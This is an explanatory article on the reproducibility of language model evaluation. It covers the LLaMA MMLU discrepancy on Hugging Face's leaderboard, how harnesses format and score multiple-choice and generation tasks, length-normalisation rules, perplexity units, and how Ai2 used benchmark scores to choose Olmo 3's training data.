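# Reproducibility of evaluation in open language model development

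## What does it mean to reproduce a language model's score?

Reproducibility of evaluation is the extent to which a language model gets the same result when someone tests it again. Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. They compare the scores with those of rival models and of their own earlier versions. A 2023 dispute over LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, showed how much of a score can come from the marking software, even though developers compare scores as if they were properties of the model alone.

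Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its four tests was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Users noticed that the LLaMA models' MMLU scores were far lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper. To find out why, the leaderboard's team ran MMLU on eight models with three programs: the original code from the benchmark's creators at Berkeley, Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), and the LM Evaluation Harness from the non-profit EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results, shown here as percentages of questions answered correctly.

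| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

### One question, three programs

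The Berkeley, HELM and EleutherAI programs format MMLU questions slightly differently. For a question about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation, all three show the model five solved examples, then the question, its four options and the word "Answer". The Berkeley and HELM prompts begin with a line that names the subject, while the EleutherAI prompt left out that line and had "Choices" above the options.

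The programs differ much more in how they mark answers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose the correct answer is A, and after "Answer" a model gives 20 percent to the letter A, less to B, C and D, and 30 percent to an irrelevant word. The Berkeley code compares only the four letters, so it marks the model correct. HELM takes the most probable next token as the answer, which here is the irrelevant word, so it marks the model wrong. EleutherAI's program, in its January 2023 version, computed the probability of each complete answer, letter and sentence together, and picked the most probable. That method can mark a model wrong even when it ranks A highest among the letters, if the sentence after D is more predictable.

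The choice of code affected models differently. LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower with EleutherAI's version than with Berkeley's, while GPT-NeoX-20B, which did barely better than guessing with Berkeley's, scored about seven points higher. Adding the same number to every score would therefore not have corrected the table. The order of models also changed. Falcon 40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, beat LLaMA 65B by four points with EleutherAI's version, which the leaderboard used, and lost to it by almost eight with Berkeley's.

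A second cause was a fault in the way EleutherAI's program split text into tokens. Users reported in *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face's leaderboard site, that the fault put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. One user estimated that a later version of the software raised LLaMA scores by about five points on average. Neither the thread nor the blog post shows how much of the gap came from each cause. Contributors fixed the fault and rewrote the MMLU test to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face corrected its table.

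Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after scoring more than 11,000 models, but the underlying problem has persisted. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested one set of weights on 1,000 MMLU questions and got scores ranging from 21.1 to 77.2 percent. The lowest score came from a program that looked for the answer letter at a position where the model's chat format did not reliably put it.

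### What goes into a test

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them at one point in training. The model writes text by picking a token, appending it to the text so far and repeating. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. An evaluation harness is the software that sends the items to the model, scores the answers and reports the result. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses.

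Some benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The software that turns a model into an agent is called a scaffold, and it consists of prompts, tools, memory handling and stopping rules. Many developers also call it a "harness", a name shared with the program that scores the results, so the two are easily confused. The environment is the machine, files, services and network the agent acts on. To repeat an agent's task, a team has to rebuild both the scaffold and the environment, whereas an MMLU question is a few lines of text that anyone can send again.

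How much of this an outsider can rerun depends on what the developer has released. Anyone can download an open-weight model, repeat a benchmark on it with any harness, and read off the token probabilities that the MMLU programs need. But the weights alone are not enough to check the decisions that led to the finished model. A fully open model, such as one of EleutherAI's Pythia models, also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. An outsider can then score it at successive stages of training, retrain it with one change, or search the training data for the benchmark's questions.

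Researchers can reproduce far less with closed models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many commercial interfaces withhold token probabilities. They also recall that the LLaMA team had to copy scores for PaLM and Chinchilla from technical reports because outsiders could not run those models.

Open weights help people reproduce a score only if they run the model themselves. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through a single commercial provider, which stopped offering four of them within ten weeks. Someone with the weights and enough hardware could still run those four, though probably not on the provider's exact software.

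### Who repeats the test, and with what

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists, gives its current definitions of three standard terms in *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020). Repeatability means that the same team gets the same measurement again with the same set-up. Reproducibility means that a different team gets it with the same set-up, which in computing amounts to using the original authors' code and data. Replicability means that a different team gets it with a set-up it built independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that the society had swapped "reproduced" and "replicated", so some older papers use the two words the other way round. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveyed the literature and found no single agreed definition.

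In these terms, LLaMA 65B's MMLU score was reproducible, because Hugging Face came close to the published figure using the Berkeley code, which Meta's team had adapted. HELM, an independent program, also replicated the score, but EleutherAI's program, which is independent too, did not. Whether the score replicates therefore depends on which program is used.

Even using "the same set-up" is harder than it sounds. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on fourteen of HELM's benchmarks and compared the results with Stanford's official records, item by item. On one benchmark, the two runs had selected different examples from the same dataset because a change in the data-processing software had reordered its rows. On another, the official record contained empty answers from the Pythia models, all marked zero, whereas the rerun produced text and low but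 non-zero scores. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that reruns of studies that use commercial models fit neither "reproducibility" nor "replicability", since the models change and the published materials are incomplete.

### Outputs, score and conclusion

Reproducibility also depends on what has to match. Gundersen distinguishes the outcome of an experiment, the analysis of that outcome, and the interpretation of the analysis. For a language model, these roughly correspond to the exact output tokens, the score within a stated tolerance, and the conclusion, which is usually that one model is better than another. An attempt to reproduce a result can fail on any one of these and still succeed on another.

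Verma measured a case in which the outputs changed but the score barely changed. Three models answered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, always taking the most probable token. Each ran once with prefix caching, which reuses computations for text that several prompts share, and once without it. Over five batches of 200 problems, the wording of the answer changed on 34 to 47 percent of problems, depending on the model. Average accuracy moved by less than one point, within the variation between batches. Between 1 and 2 percent of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger number went from wrong to right. These changes are probably harmless when comparing two models, but they matter to someone tracing a bug in one particular answer. Verma advises stating which kind of reproducibility a test requires before running it.

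Hugging Face's table contains the opposite case, in which a conclusion is reproduced but the scores are not. All three programs rank the four LLaMA models by size, with 65B first and 7B last, although their scores differ by up to 15 points. The order of LLaMA 65B and Falcon 40B, however, differs between programs.

*Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) measures this as the share of the original pairwise rankings that a repeat experiment confirms. Eight models make 28 pairs. With the Berkeley code as the original, HELM confirms 26 of them and EleutherAI's early version confirms 23. One of the five pairs that EleutherAI's version reversed determined which model ranked first, but the measure gives that pair the same weight as a pair of weak models scoring near chance.

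*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) argues that some variation remains however much code and data researchers share, so they should measure how close two results are instead of declaring one of them "not reproduced". ACM asks for agreement within an acceptable tolerance, and for any differences to leave a paper's main claims unchanged. The first condition doesn't guarantee the second. If the tolerance is two points and two models' scores differ by one, a rerun can keep both scores within tolerance but reverse the models' ranking.

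Sarkar tested a ranking of eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt as a list of labelled parts. Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts with replacement and rebuilt the ranking each time. The last-placed model stayed last in 99 percent of the new rankings, but the top two models each kept their place in only 68 percent. The same data and metric therefore supported a firm conclusion about the worst model but not about the best.

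### Why this matters during development

An incorrect ranking misleads readers when it is published, and inside a development team it can also lead to a worse model. A team may train two small models on different mixtures of data, score both, and use the winner's mixture for a larger and far more expensive run. If the ranking is wrong, the larger model is trained on the worse mixture, and the team may never test the better one again. The Open LLM Leaderboard started as an internal evaluation tool, according to Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*.

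Hugging Face imagines a team that retrains LLaMA 65B perfectly, scores it with EleutherAI's early code, compares the result of 48.8 with the published figure, and wrongly concludes that the training failed. Biderman and colleagues describe how a similar mistake could have happened with their own GPT-NeoX-20B. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model scores 72.4 percent when the program compares the probabilities of the answer texts, and 26.5 percent when the model chooses among lettered options. If the lettered format had been the convention at the time, they write, the developers might well have decided that their training data was worthless and spent a great deal of time and computation on the wrong problem.

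Those gaps are so large that a careful team would probably investigate them. Small gaps are easier to accept without checking. Verma compared Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, with a compressed copy of it. The copy did about as well on MMLU and GSM8K but scored three points lower on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a three-point gap is five problems. When Verma repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B, the compressed copy scored three points higher. A developer who saw only the first result might conclude that compression damages coding ability and plan around that. Single runs can't show whether compression affects the two models differently or both results are due to chance.

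### Reproducible and wrong

A score can also be reproducible and still measure the wrong thing. In another of Verma's experiments, Qwen3-8B solved 0.08 percent of the GSM8K problems when the software cut its answers off after eight tokens, and 93.18 percent when it allowed 1,024. Another team using the eight-token limit would presumably reproduce the lower score closely, but that score would reflect the limit rather than the model's ability to solve the problems.

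The leaderboard had a milder version of this fault. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* acknowledges that the leaderboard's GSM8K test treated a colon as the end of an answer, which lowered the scores of many models that wrote at length. Some developers had also fine-tuned their models on GSM8K material, so a high score was no longer strong evidence of general mathematical ability. Some answers in MMLU's key were wrong, so a model that answered those questions correctly lost the mark on any harness and on every run.

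## How does an evaluation harness turn a model into a score?

Each step from a benchmark's items to a model's score involves choices that the benchmark's creators often left open. Many popular benchmarks predate the practice of prompting models, so they came with no instructions for it, and later teams had to write their own. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which gave LLaMA 65B its disputed score of 48.8, shows where these choices arise.

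### One item from start to finish

ARC-Easy, the school science benchmark, includes the question "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the correct answer is iron.

The harness first downloads the dataset, in which each row holds one item as a set of named fields. A short configuration file specifies how the program uses those fields. In the ARC-Easy file that Biderman and colleagues print, a template puts "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" on the line below. Other lines specify the metric and the fields that hold the answer options and the correct answer. The prompt ends with "Answer:" and leaves out the four options. Changing two lines of the file would make the program list the options with letters in the prompt.

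When conventions for a template conflict, EleutherAI first follows whatever the teams that train models agree on, even if the benchmark's official code differs. Biderman and colleagues explain that these teams are hard to persuade and that many don't let outsiders test their models, so copying their procedure is the only way to get comparable numbers.

The harness can also put worked examples (items with their answers filled in) before the question. It takes them from a part of the dataset reserved for examples if there is one, otherwise from the training or validation items, and as a last resort from other test items. The MMLU file specifies the first few items of a reserved set, so every run shows the model the same examples.

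Chat models need one more step because they were trained on conversations in which special markers separate the speakers. A chat template specifies how to place those markers around a prompt. The harness can send a model either plain text or a list of chat messages, which the template converts into text.

For the question about Earth's core, the program makes four requests, one for each option, and each returns the probability that the option follows the prompt. The item earns one mark if "iron" scores highest and none otherwise. The lm-evaluation-harness documentation, *Concepts & Architecture*, divides the marking into four steps. First, a filter cleans the reply, for instance by extracting a number from a paragraph. The program then compares the result with the key, merges repeated answers to the same item if there are any, and combines the marks of all items into one number, usually their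 mean. ARC-Easy needs only the comparison and the mean.

### Three kinds of request

Biderman and colleagues trace much of this machinery to the difficulty of recognizing when two differently worded sentences express the same answer. The best automatic tools for doing so are language models, which are also what is being tested. Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because the list of possible answers is fixed.

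The request in the ARC-Easy example is for the likelihood of a continuation. The harness joins the prompt and one option, runs the model once over the whole text, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the option's tokens. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities but avoids extremely small numbers. If all the options are single tokens, such as the letters A to D, one run covers them all. Choosing the option with the best result is called likelihood scoring.

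The space between the prompt and the option is easy to misplace. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach a space to the word that follows it. If the prompt ended with a space, the space and "iron" would become separate tokens, a split that rarely occurs in training data. EleutherAI therefore moves the space from the end of the prompt to the start of the option.

The harness can also request the likelihood of a whole text without a preceding question. It uses this likelihood to calculate perplexity and bits per byte, which are explained below.

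The remaining type is generation scoring. The model writes freely until it produces a stop sequence, such as a blank line, or reaches a length limit, and the harness then searches the text for an answer. This is closer to how people use models, but a correct answer in an unexpected format can earn no mark. Batzner and colleagues traced the empty Pythia answers in Stanford's HELM records to this kind of fault. The model had written something each time, but its replies began with a line break, which HELM's settings for that benchmark used as the stop sequence, so the software cut every reply down to nothing before marking it.

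Interfaces that withhold token probabilities support only generation. *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, EleutherAI's public description of the program, lists the OpenAI and Anthropic chat interfaces among these. All three request types work with vLLM, an inference engine (software that runs a model's weights to produce text).

Likelihood scoring also takes much less compute, because it needs at most one run of the model per option, while generation needs one run per token. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) rewrote four generation benchmarks as multiple-choice tests and cut evaluation time by a factor of more than 35 on average. Within each of the eight open models tested, scores on the two versions moved together across training checkpoints, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.87. A method that measured only the likelihood of the correct answer took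 even less compute. It worked well on GSM8K but correlated negatively with the original scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The likelihood of the correct answer can rise during training while a wrong answer remains more likely.

### Choosing a letter or completing the text

Harnesses pose multiple-choice questions in two main ways. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the harness compares the probabilities of the letters. In the completion format, which the ARC-Easy file uses, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness compares the probabilities of the answer texts.

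Weak models fail at the lettered format even on questions they can answer by completion, as GPT-NeoX-20B did on ARC-Easy. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on fifteen base models, which are trained only to continue text. On ARC-Easy, eight of them scored 24 to 28 percent by letter, about what guessing would give, but 63 to 81 percent by completion. To answer by letter, a model has to identify the right option, find its label in the list and produce that label. Training on ordinary text gives it little practice at this but a lot of practice at completing sentences.

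The ability to answer by letter appears partway through training. Gu and colleagues scored checkpoints of OLMo-7B-0424, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU in both formats. The lettered score stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while the completion score was already informative before then.

Later the advantage reverses. Llama 3 70B gets 93.7 percent on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, by letter but only 69.0 percent by completion. The completion format presents each option separately, so the model can't compare them. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense on its own, and the model may assign a higher probability to a different wording of the right answer. WinoGrande is one exception. It tests which of two words fits a sentence, a task close to ordinary text prediction, and Llama 3 70B does better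 on it by completion, with 84.1 percent against 79.6.

EleutherAI's early MMLU test, which listed the options but compared whole answers, was a hybrid of the two formats. Once the first few words of an answer show which option the model is copying, the remaining words are almost certain, so the answer's length matters less than in pure completion. Gu and colleagues report that hybrid scores usually fall between those of the other two formats.

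### Four ways to compare answer texts

In the completion format the harness still needs a rule for comparing answers of different lengths. Let q be the prompt and a an answer made of the tokens a₁ to aₘ. The log-probability of the answer is

log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | q, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

Every term is zero or negative, so each extra token tends to lower the sum. EleutherAI describes four rules for dealing with this. In the table, L is the sum above, and U is the log-probability of the same answer after a neutral prompt that omits the question, such as "Answer:".

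| Rule | Score of an option | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | L | Tends to favour short answers |
| Per token | L ÷ number of tokens | Corrects for length, but depends on how the tokenizer splits words |
| Per character | L ÷ number of characters | Corrects for length in the same way for every tokenizer |
| Unconditional | L − U | Measures how much the question raises the answer's probability |

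EleutherAI's software divides by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than characters. The result is the same in plain English, where each character takes one byte, but accented letters and characters in most other scripts take more. The unconditional rule needs an extra run of the model to obtain U.

An invented example shows how the rules can give different results. The question is "What gives a plant the energy to make sugar?" and the right answer is "photons from the sun". A model produces the following values, using natural logarithms.

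| | soil | the air around it | photons from the sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Characters | 4 | 17 | 20 |
| L, with the question | −3.0 | −5.0 | −8.0 |
| U, without the question | −7.0 | −11.0 | −17.0 |
| Per token | −3.00 | −1.25 | −1.60 |
| Per character | −0.75 | −0.29 | −0.40 |
| Unconditional, L − U | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

The highest number wins in each row. The raw sum picks "soil", a short and common word. Dividing by tokens or characters picks "the air around it", whose words are easy to predict. Only the unconditional rule picks the right answer, "photons from the sun". That phrase is unlikely on its own, but the question makes it about 8,000 times more likely, compared with about 400 times for "the air around it" and 55 times for "soil".

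None of the rules is best in every case. Dividing by characters can even do harm when the answers are "yes" and "no". Suppose a model gives "no" a log-probability of −0.6 and "yes" −0.8. "No" is more probable, but dividing by the number of characters gives −0.30 for "no" and −0.27 for "yes", so the harness picks "yes" because it has one more letter.

EleutherAI leaves out the per-token length correction because two models could give every text the same probability and still get different scores if their tokenizers split the answers differently. Gu and colleagues consider this irrelevant, since the harness only ranks one model's answers against each other. EleutherAI's objection does apply to comparisons between models, because different splits can change which answer scores highest. In practice, the two length corrections give similar results when the answers are long or similar in length.

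### What OLMES fixes

A label such as "25-shot ARC-Challenge" gives the benchmark and the number of worked examples but leaves most of these choices open. Meta reported 78.6 percent under that label for Llama 3 8B, using the letter format, while Hugging Face's leaderboard reported 60.2 percent for the same model, using the completion format. OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, specifies the whole procedure for ten multiple-choice benchmarks and gives a reason for each choice.

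| Choice | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Test items if their answers are public, otherwise validation items; usually a fixed sample of 1,000 if there are more than 1,500 | Prompt format and other choices generally matter more than the extra items |
| Prompt | "Question:" and "Answer:", with a few exceptions | Makes the task clear without long instructions |
| Letters | A, B, C and so on, each with a space in front | The letter in the list and the letter in the answer become the same token |
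| Worked examples | Five, chosen by hand from the training items | Ensures good examples and a balance of answers; more than five rarely helps |
| Comparing answer texts | One rule for each benchmark | Suits the kind of answers in that benchmark |
| Format | Run both and report the higher score | Weak models need completion, strong ones do better with letters |
| MMLU average | Mean of the 57 subject scores | Reflects the range of subjects |
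| Input length | At most 2,048 tokens | Treats all models alike |

Three benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, use the unconditional rule because their answers often contain unusual wording. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the rule raised the fifteen models' average score from 33.0 percent with raw sums to 54.1 percent. Five other benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Easy, use the per-character rule, which gave the best or nearly the best scores without an extra run. WinoGrande uses raw sums because the scored text is identical for both options and only the words before it differ.

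BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also uses raw sums, even though the per-character rule gave seven of the fifteen models their best score. Gu and colleagues dismiss that gain as an accident of "yes" being longer than "no". They chose a defensible rule for this benchmark, even though it lowered some scores.

Papers disagree on whether to average MMLU scores over all questions or over subjects. Biderman and colleagues call the mean over all questions correct because the official code uses it, and say the choice changes results by several percentage points. Among the fifteen models in OLMES, the difference was at most 1.6 points.

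Reporting the higher of two formats makes models harder to compare when one is scored by letter and another by completion. On ARC-Challenge, OLMES reports 54.2 percent for Llama 2 7B by completion and 67.3 percent for Llama 2 13B by letter, a gap of 13 points. The gap is two points if both models are scored by completion and almost 15 if both are scored by letter. The larger model leads in either format, but the size of its lead depends mostly on its skill with letters, which readers can't tell from the final scores alone.

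Small departures from the OLMES standard seem to matter little. Gu and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks after changing the punctuation and wording of the prompts, replacing three of the five worked examples, and then doing both. The average over all four versions was never more than 1.4 points from the OLMES score. They used only natural prompts and balanced examples, so the result doesn't cover more unusual formats. The 2024 standard also leaves out generation scoring.

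### Perplexity and bits per byte

Developers can also test a model without any questions by measuring how well it predicts ordinary text. The harness requests the likelihood of the whole text and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sum with its sign reversed is the total loss. Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(total loss ÷ number of tokens)

A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were guessing among five equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Perplexities are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers, because a tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces spreads the same total loss over more tokens, which lowers the perplexity without improving prediction.

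Bits per byte avoids this by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model:

bits per byte = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms into bits. The result is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text. It also equals the number of tokens per byte multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity.

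Batzner and colleagues show how easy it is to overlook the unit of a perplexity score. They compare two measurements of Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A script that came with GPTQ, a model compression method, gives a perplexity of 5.47, and the LM Evaluation Harness gives 8.79. They report that the total loss is the same, but the script divides it by the number of tokens and the harness by the number of words.

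The natural logarithm of perplexity is the loss, so a perplexity of 5.47 per token is a loss of 1.70 per token, and 8.79 per word is a loss of 2.17 per word. The two agree if the text has 1.28 tokens per word. The figures came from separate programs, so this ratio depends on both having found the same total loss. If a word and its space took 5.5 bytes on average, the same loss would be about 0.57 bits per byte.

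Someone who measured a compressed Llama-2-7B with the harness and compared the result with the script's 5.47 could conclude that compression had seriously damaged the model, even if it had changed nothing. The unit also affects comparisons between models. OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. Its perplexity is twice Llama-2-7B's when measured per token, but only 1.4 times when measured per word.

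The harness also has to split documents that are too long for the model to read at once. If a model can read 2,048 tokens at once, a document of 4,500 tokens has to be cut into three pieces. The first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because the model sees little or nothing before them. A model that can read longer pieces has fewer such tokens, which is part of why it gets a better score. Overlapping the pieces reduces the problem, but if each piece starts a quarter of its length after the previous one, the measurement takes about four times as much computation. EleutherAI uses pieces that don't overlap.

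### The same steps in HELM and Inspect

In Stanford's HELM, a scenario supplies the items, an adapter turns them into prompts and requests, and metrics score the replies. HELM calls the lettered format "joint", the completion format "separate", and completion with the unconditional rule "separate calibrated". It sets a default format for each benchmark. HELM also specifies which benchmarks to run, whereas EleutherAI's program leaves that choice to the user.

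Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, builds a task from a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver produces the final answer to each item, either through a single call to the model or through an agent that uses tools over many steps, which makes Inspect well suited to testing agents. On multiple-choice questions, Inspect's standard solver has the model write out a letter, so the score is based on generated text even when the model's token probabilities are available.

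## How is evaluation built into the training of an open model?

Developers leave most of the scores they compute out of their published tables. They use these scores to decide which data to train on, which settings to use and which checkpoint to keep. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are a useful example because they are fully open. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests used to develop the third generation, which has models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B).

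In pretraining, Olmo 3 learned to predict the next token in almost six trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens of selected text with far more mathematics, code and question answering, and a third stage taught the model to handle long documents. These three stages produced a base model, which post-training turned into models that hold conversations or reason at length before answering.

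| Point in development | What the team scored | What the scores decided |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Models with 30 million to 1 billion parameters | The mixture of pretraining data |
| Pretraining | Checkpoints of the main run | Whether the run was on course |
| Midtraining | Short runs on single datasets, then full-length runs on mixtures | Which datasets to include |
| Long documents | Trial runs, on a benchmark called RULER | Documents and training settings |
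| Post-training | Fine-tuned models, on reasoning and chat benchmarks | Data, settings and final checkpoint |
| After all decisions | The base model, on four held-out benchmarks | Nothing |

### How often does a small experiment pick the right data?

Developers who use small models to choose a training data mixture assume that the best mixture at small scale will also be best for a large model. To check this, someone has to train large models on the other mixtures too.

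*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. It used three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, but stopped most of the repeat runs early. For every pair of collections, it checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better 1B models, as measured by average accuracy on the ten OLMES benchmarks.

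Experiments with 150-million-parameter models identified the better dataset in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each model takes roughly 2 percent of the computation of a 1B model. A team relying on the small models would choose the worse dataset in about 60 of the 300 pairs. Many of those mistakes probably matter little, because pairs of datasets that perform similarly are the easiest to get wrong.

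Some developers train models at several small sizes, fit a curve called a scaling law to the scores, and extrapolate it to the large model. In principle this can reveal that one collection of training data will overtake another as models grow, which tests at a single size cannot. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none led to better decisions than testing at a single size with the same amount of computation.

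Reliability depended heavily on the benchmark. ARC-Easy gave dependable rankings with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's computation, while BoolQ's rankings were little better than guessing until the experiments were almost as large as the target runs.

The largest models in DataDecide have 1 billion parameters, so the 80 percent figure does not show how well small experiments predict the best data for a 32B model. Ai2 developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models of 7B or smaller, then applied it to the 32B model. Ai2 did not train 32B models on the rejected pretraining mixtures, so nobody knows how many of those choices were right for that size.

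### Why small models need bits per byte

Accuracy is not very informative when a model fails nearly every question. Small models score near chance on lettered multiple-choice questions and near zero on mathematics and programming, where one wrong step usually ruins the answer. Two models trained on different data mixtures can therefore get almost the same score even if one has learned much more.

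Bits per byte can detect progress earlier than accuracy can. The evaluation harness measures how well the model predicts the benchmark's correct answer, given the question. Suppose the correct answer is ten bytes long, and its probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million. The model will still almost never write that answer, so its accuracy stays at zero, but the bits per byte fall from about 3 to 2.

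Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested the effect of this change on the DataDecide models. The table shows the percentage of pairs that had the same winner at 150 million parameters as at 1 billion.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | Competition mathematics | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 46.0 | 76.7 |
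| MBPP | Short Python programs | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | Python functions | 74.3 | 95.7 |
| HellaSwag | Likely continuations of a text | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical knowledge | 73.3 | 72.7 |

The gains are largest on tasks that small models can hardly do. However, Heineman and colleagues define agreement using the same measure at both model sizes, so the last column shows only that bits per byte in a small model predict bits per byte in a larger one. It does not show whether they predict which larger model will solve more problems, which is what a developer ultimately wants to know.

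Magnusson and colleagues tested that directly, using the probability of the correct answer in the small models to predict accuracy in the 1B models. The predictions were correct for about 80 percent of pairs on HumanEval and MBPP, but were little better than guessing on two mathematics benchmarks. On those two, they passed 80 percent only when the researchers also ranked the 1B models by probability rather than accuracy. Perhaps 1B models solve so few mathematics problems that their order by accuracy is mostly chance. The experiments did not confirm the assumption behind choosing mathematics data by bits per byte, which is that a model that predicts correct solutions better will also produce more of them once it is large enough.

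The advantage of these measures also shrank as the experiments approached the size of the target model, and accuracy generally became the better guide.

### How Ai2 assembled its test suite

Ai2 applied these findings in OlmoBaseEval, a collection of 43 tasks for developing base models. Its Base Easy suite measures bits per byte and is for small experiments, up to about 1 billion parameters, while its Base Main suite uses the benchmarks' usual scores and is for midtraining and the main pretraining run. Ai2 decided where each measure is useful by scoring 25 small models from an earlier scaling study and 70 open-weight models from other developers. It looked for the size at which each benchmark starts to distinguish between models and the size at which scores stop rising.

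The team then grouped the benchmarks, because a new dataset usually targets a broad ability such as programming rather than one test. It ran a clustering algorithm on 23,000 scores from the 70 outside models to combine benchmarks that ranked the models similarly. It also moved some tasks by hand so that the tasks in each group shared a format. The final groups are science multiple choice, other multiple choice, written question answering, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code.

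The format of a question can affect a model's score more than its subject does. CoQA is a set of questions about short passages, and Ai2 made a multiple-choice version of it. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, scored 95.8 on that version but 12.4 when it had to write the answers. Olmo 3 32B scored 96.4 and 74.1 on the same two tests. Averaging the two formats together would hide this difference.

Finally, the team removed tasks whose scores were too erratic to guide decisions. Following Heineman and colleagues, it compared the spread of scores among similar models with the fluctuation across the last 50 checkpoints of one training run. BoolQ failed this test because models tended to switch between mostly giving the more common answer and mostly giving the less common one. The team kept CruxEval, which asks models to predict a program's input or output, but left it out of the code average because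 its fluctuations would have dominated that average. The team also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where it could, which departed from the OLMES rule.

### From test scores to a data mixture

Ettinger and colleagues used Base Easy to set the proportions of Olmo 3's pretraining data. They trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens from a different mixture. As a rule of thumb, they trained five models for each category of data, or about 120 for the 24 topics into which they had sorted web pages.

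For every task, the developers fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the proportions of each source in the data mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average across tasks, subject to a limit on how often any text could repeat. When a new source arrived late, they kept the existing mixture's proportions fixed, treated it as a single source and searched again, so they didn't have to repeat all the earlier runs.

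In tests on 1B models, the web mixture improved bits per byte by an average of 0.056 compared with the natural proportions of the data. Scores got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, but by no more than 0.035 on any of them.

The outcome depended on which tests went into the average. When the team optimized the data mixture for mathematics alone, a 1B model reached 0.586 bits per byte on mathematics, compared with 0.617 for the all-round mixture. The mathematics mixture was worse on code, at 0.497 against 0.489. By choosing the benchmarks, a developer therefore also chooses the model's training data. The team kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining because it raises benchmark scores so much that it can obscure the effect of every other source.

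### Checks while the model trains

Ai2's *In-loop evaluation tasks for language modeling* is a package of tests for use during training. Scores from the middle of a run are hard to interpret because they depend on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training, and scores tend to improve as they do. A mediocre score halfway through may therefore be due more to the learning rate than to the data.

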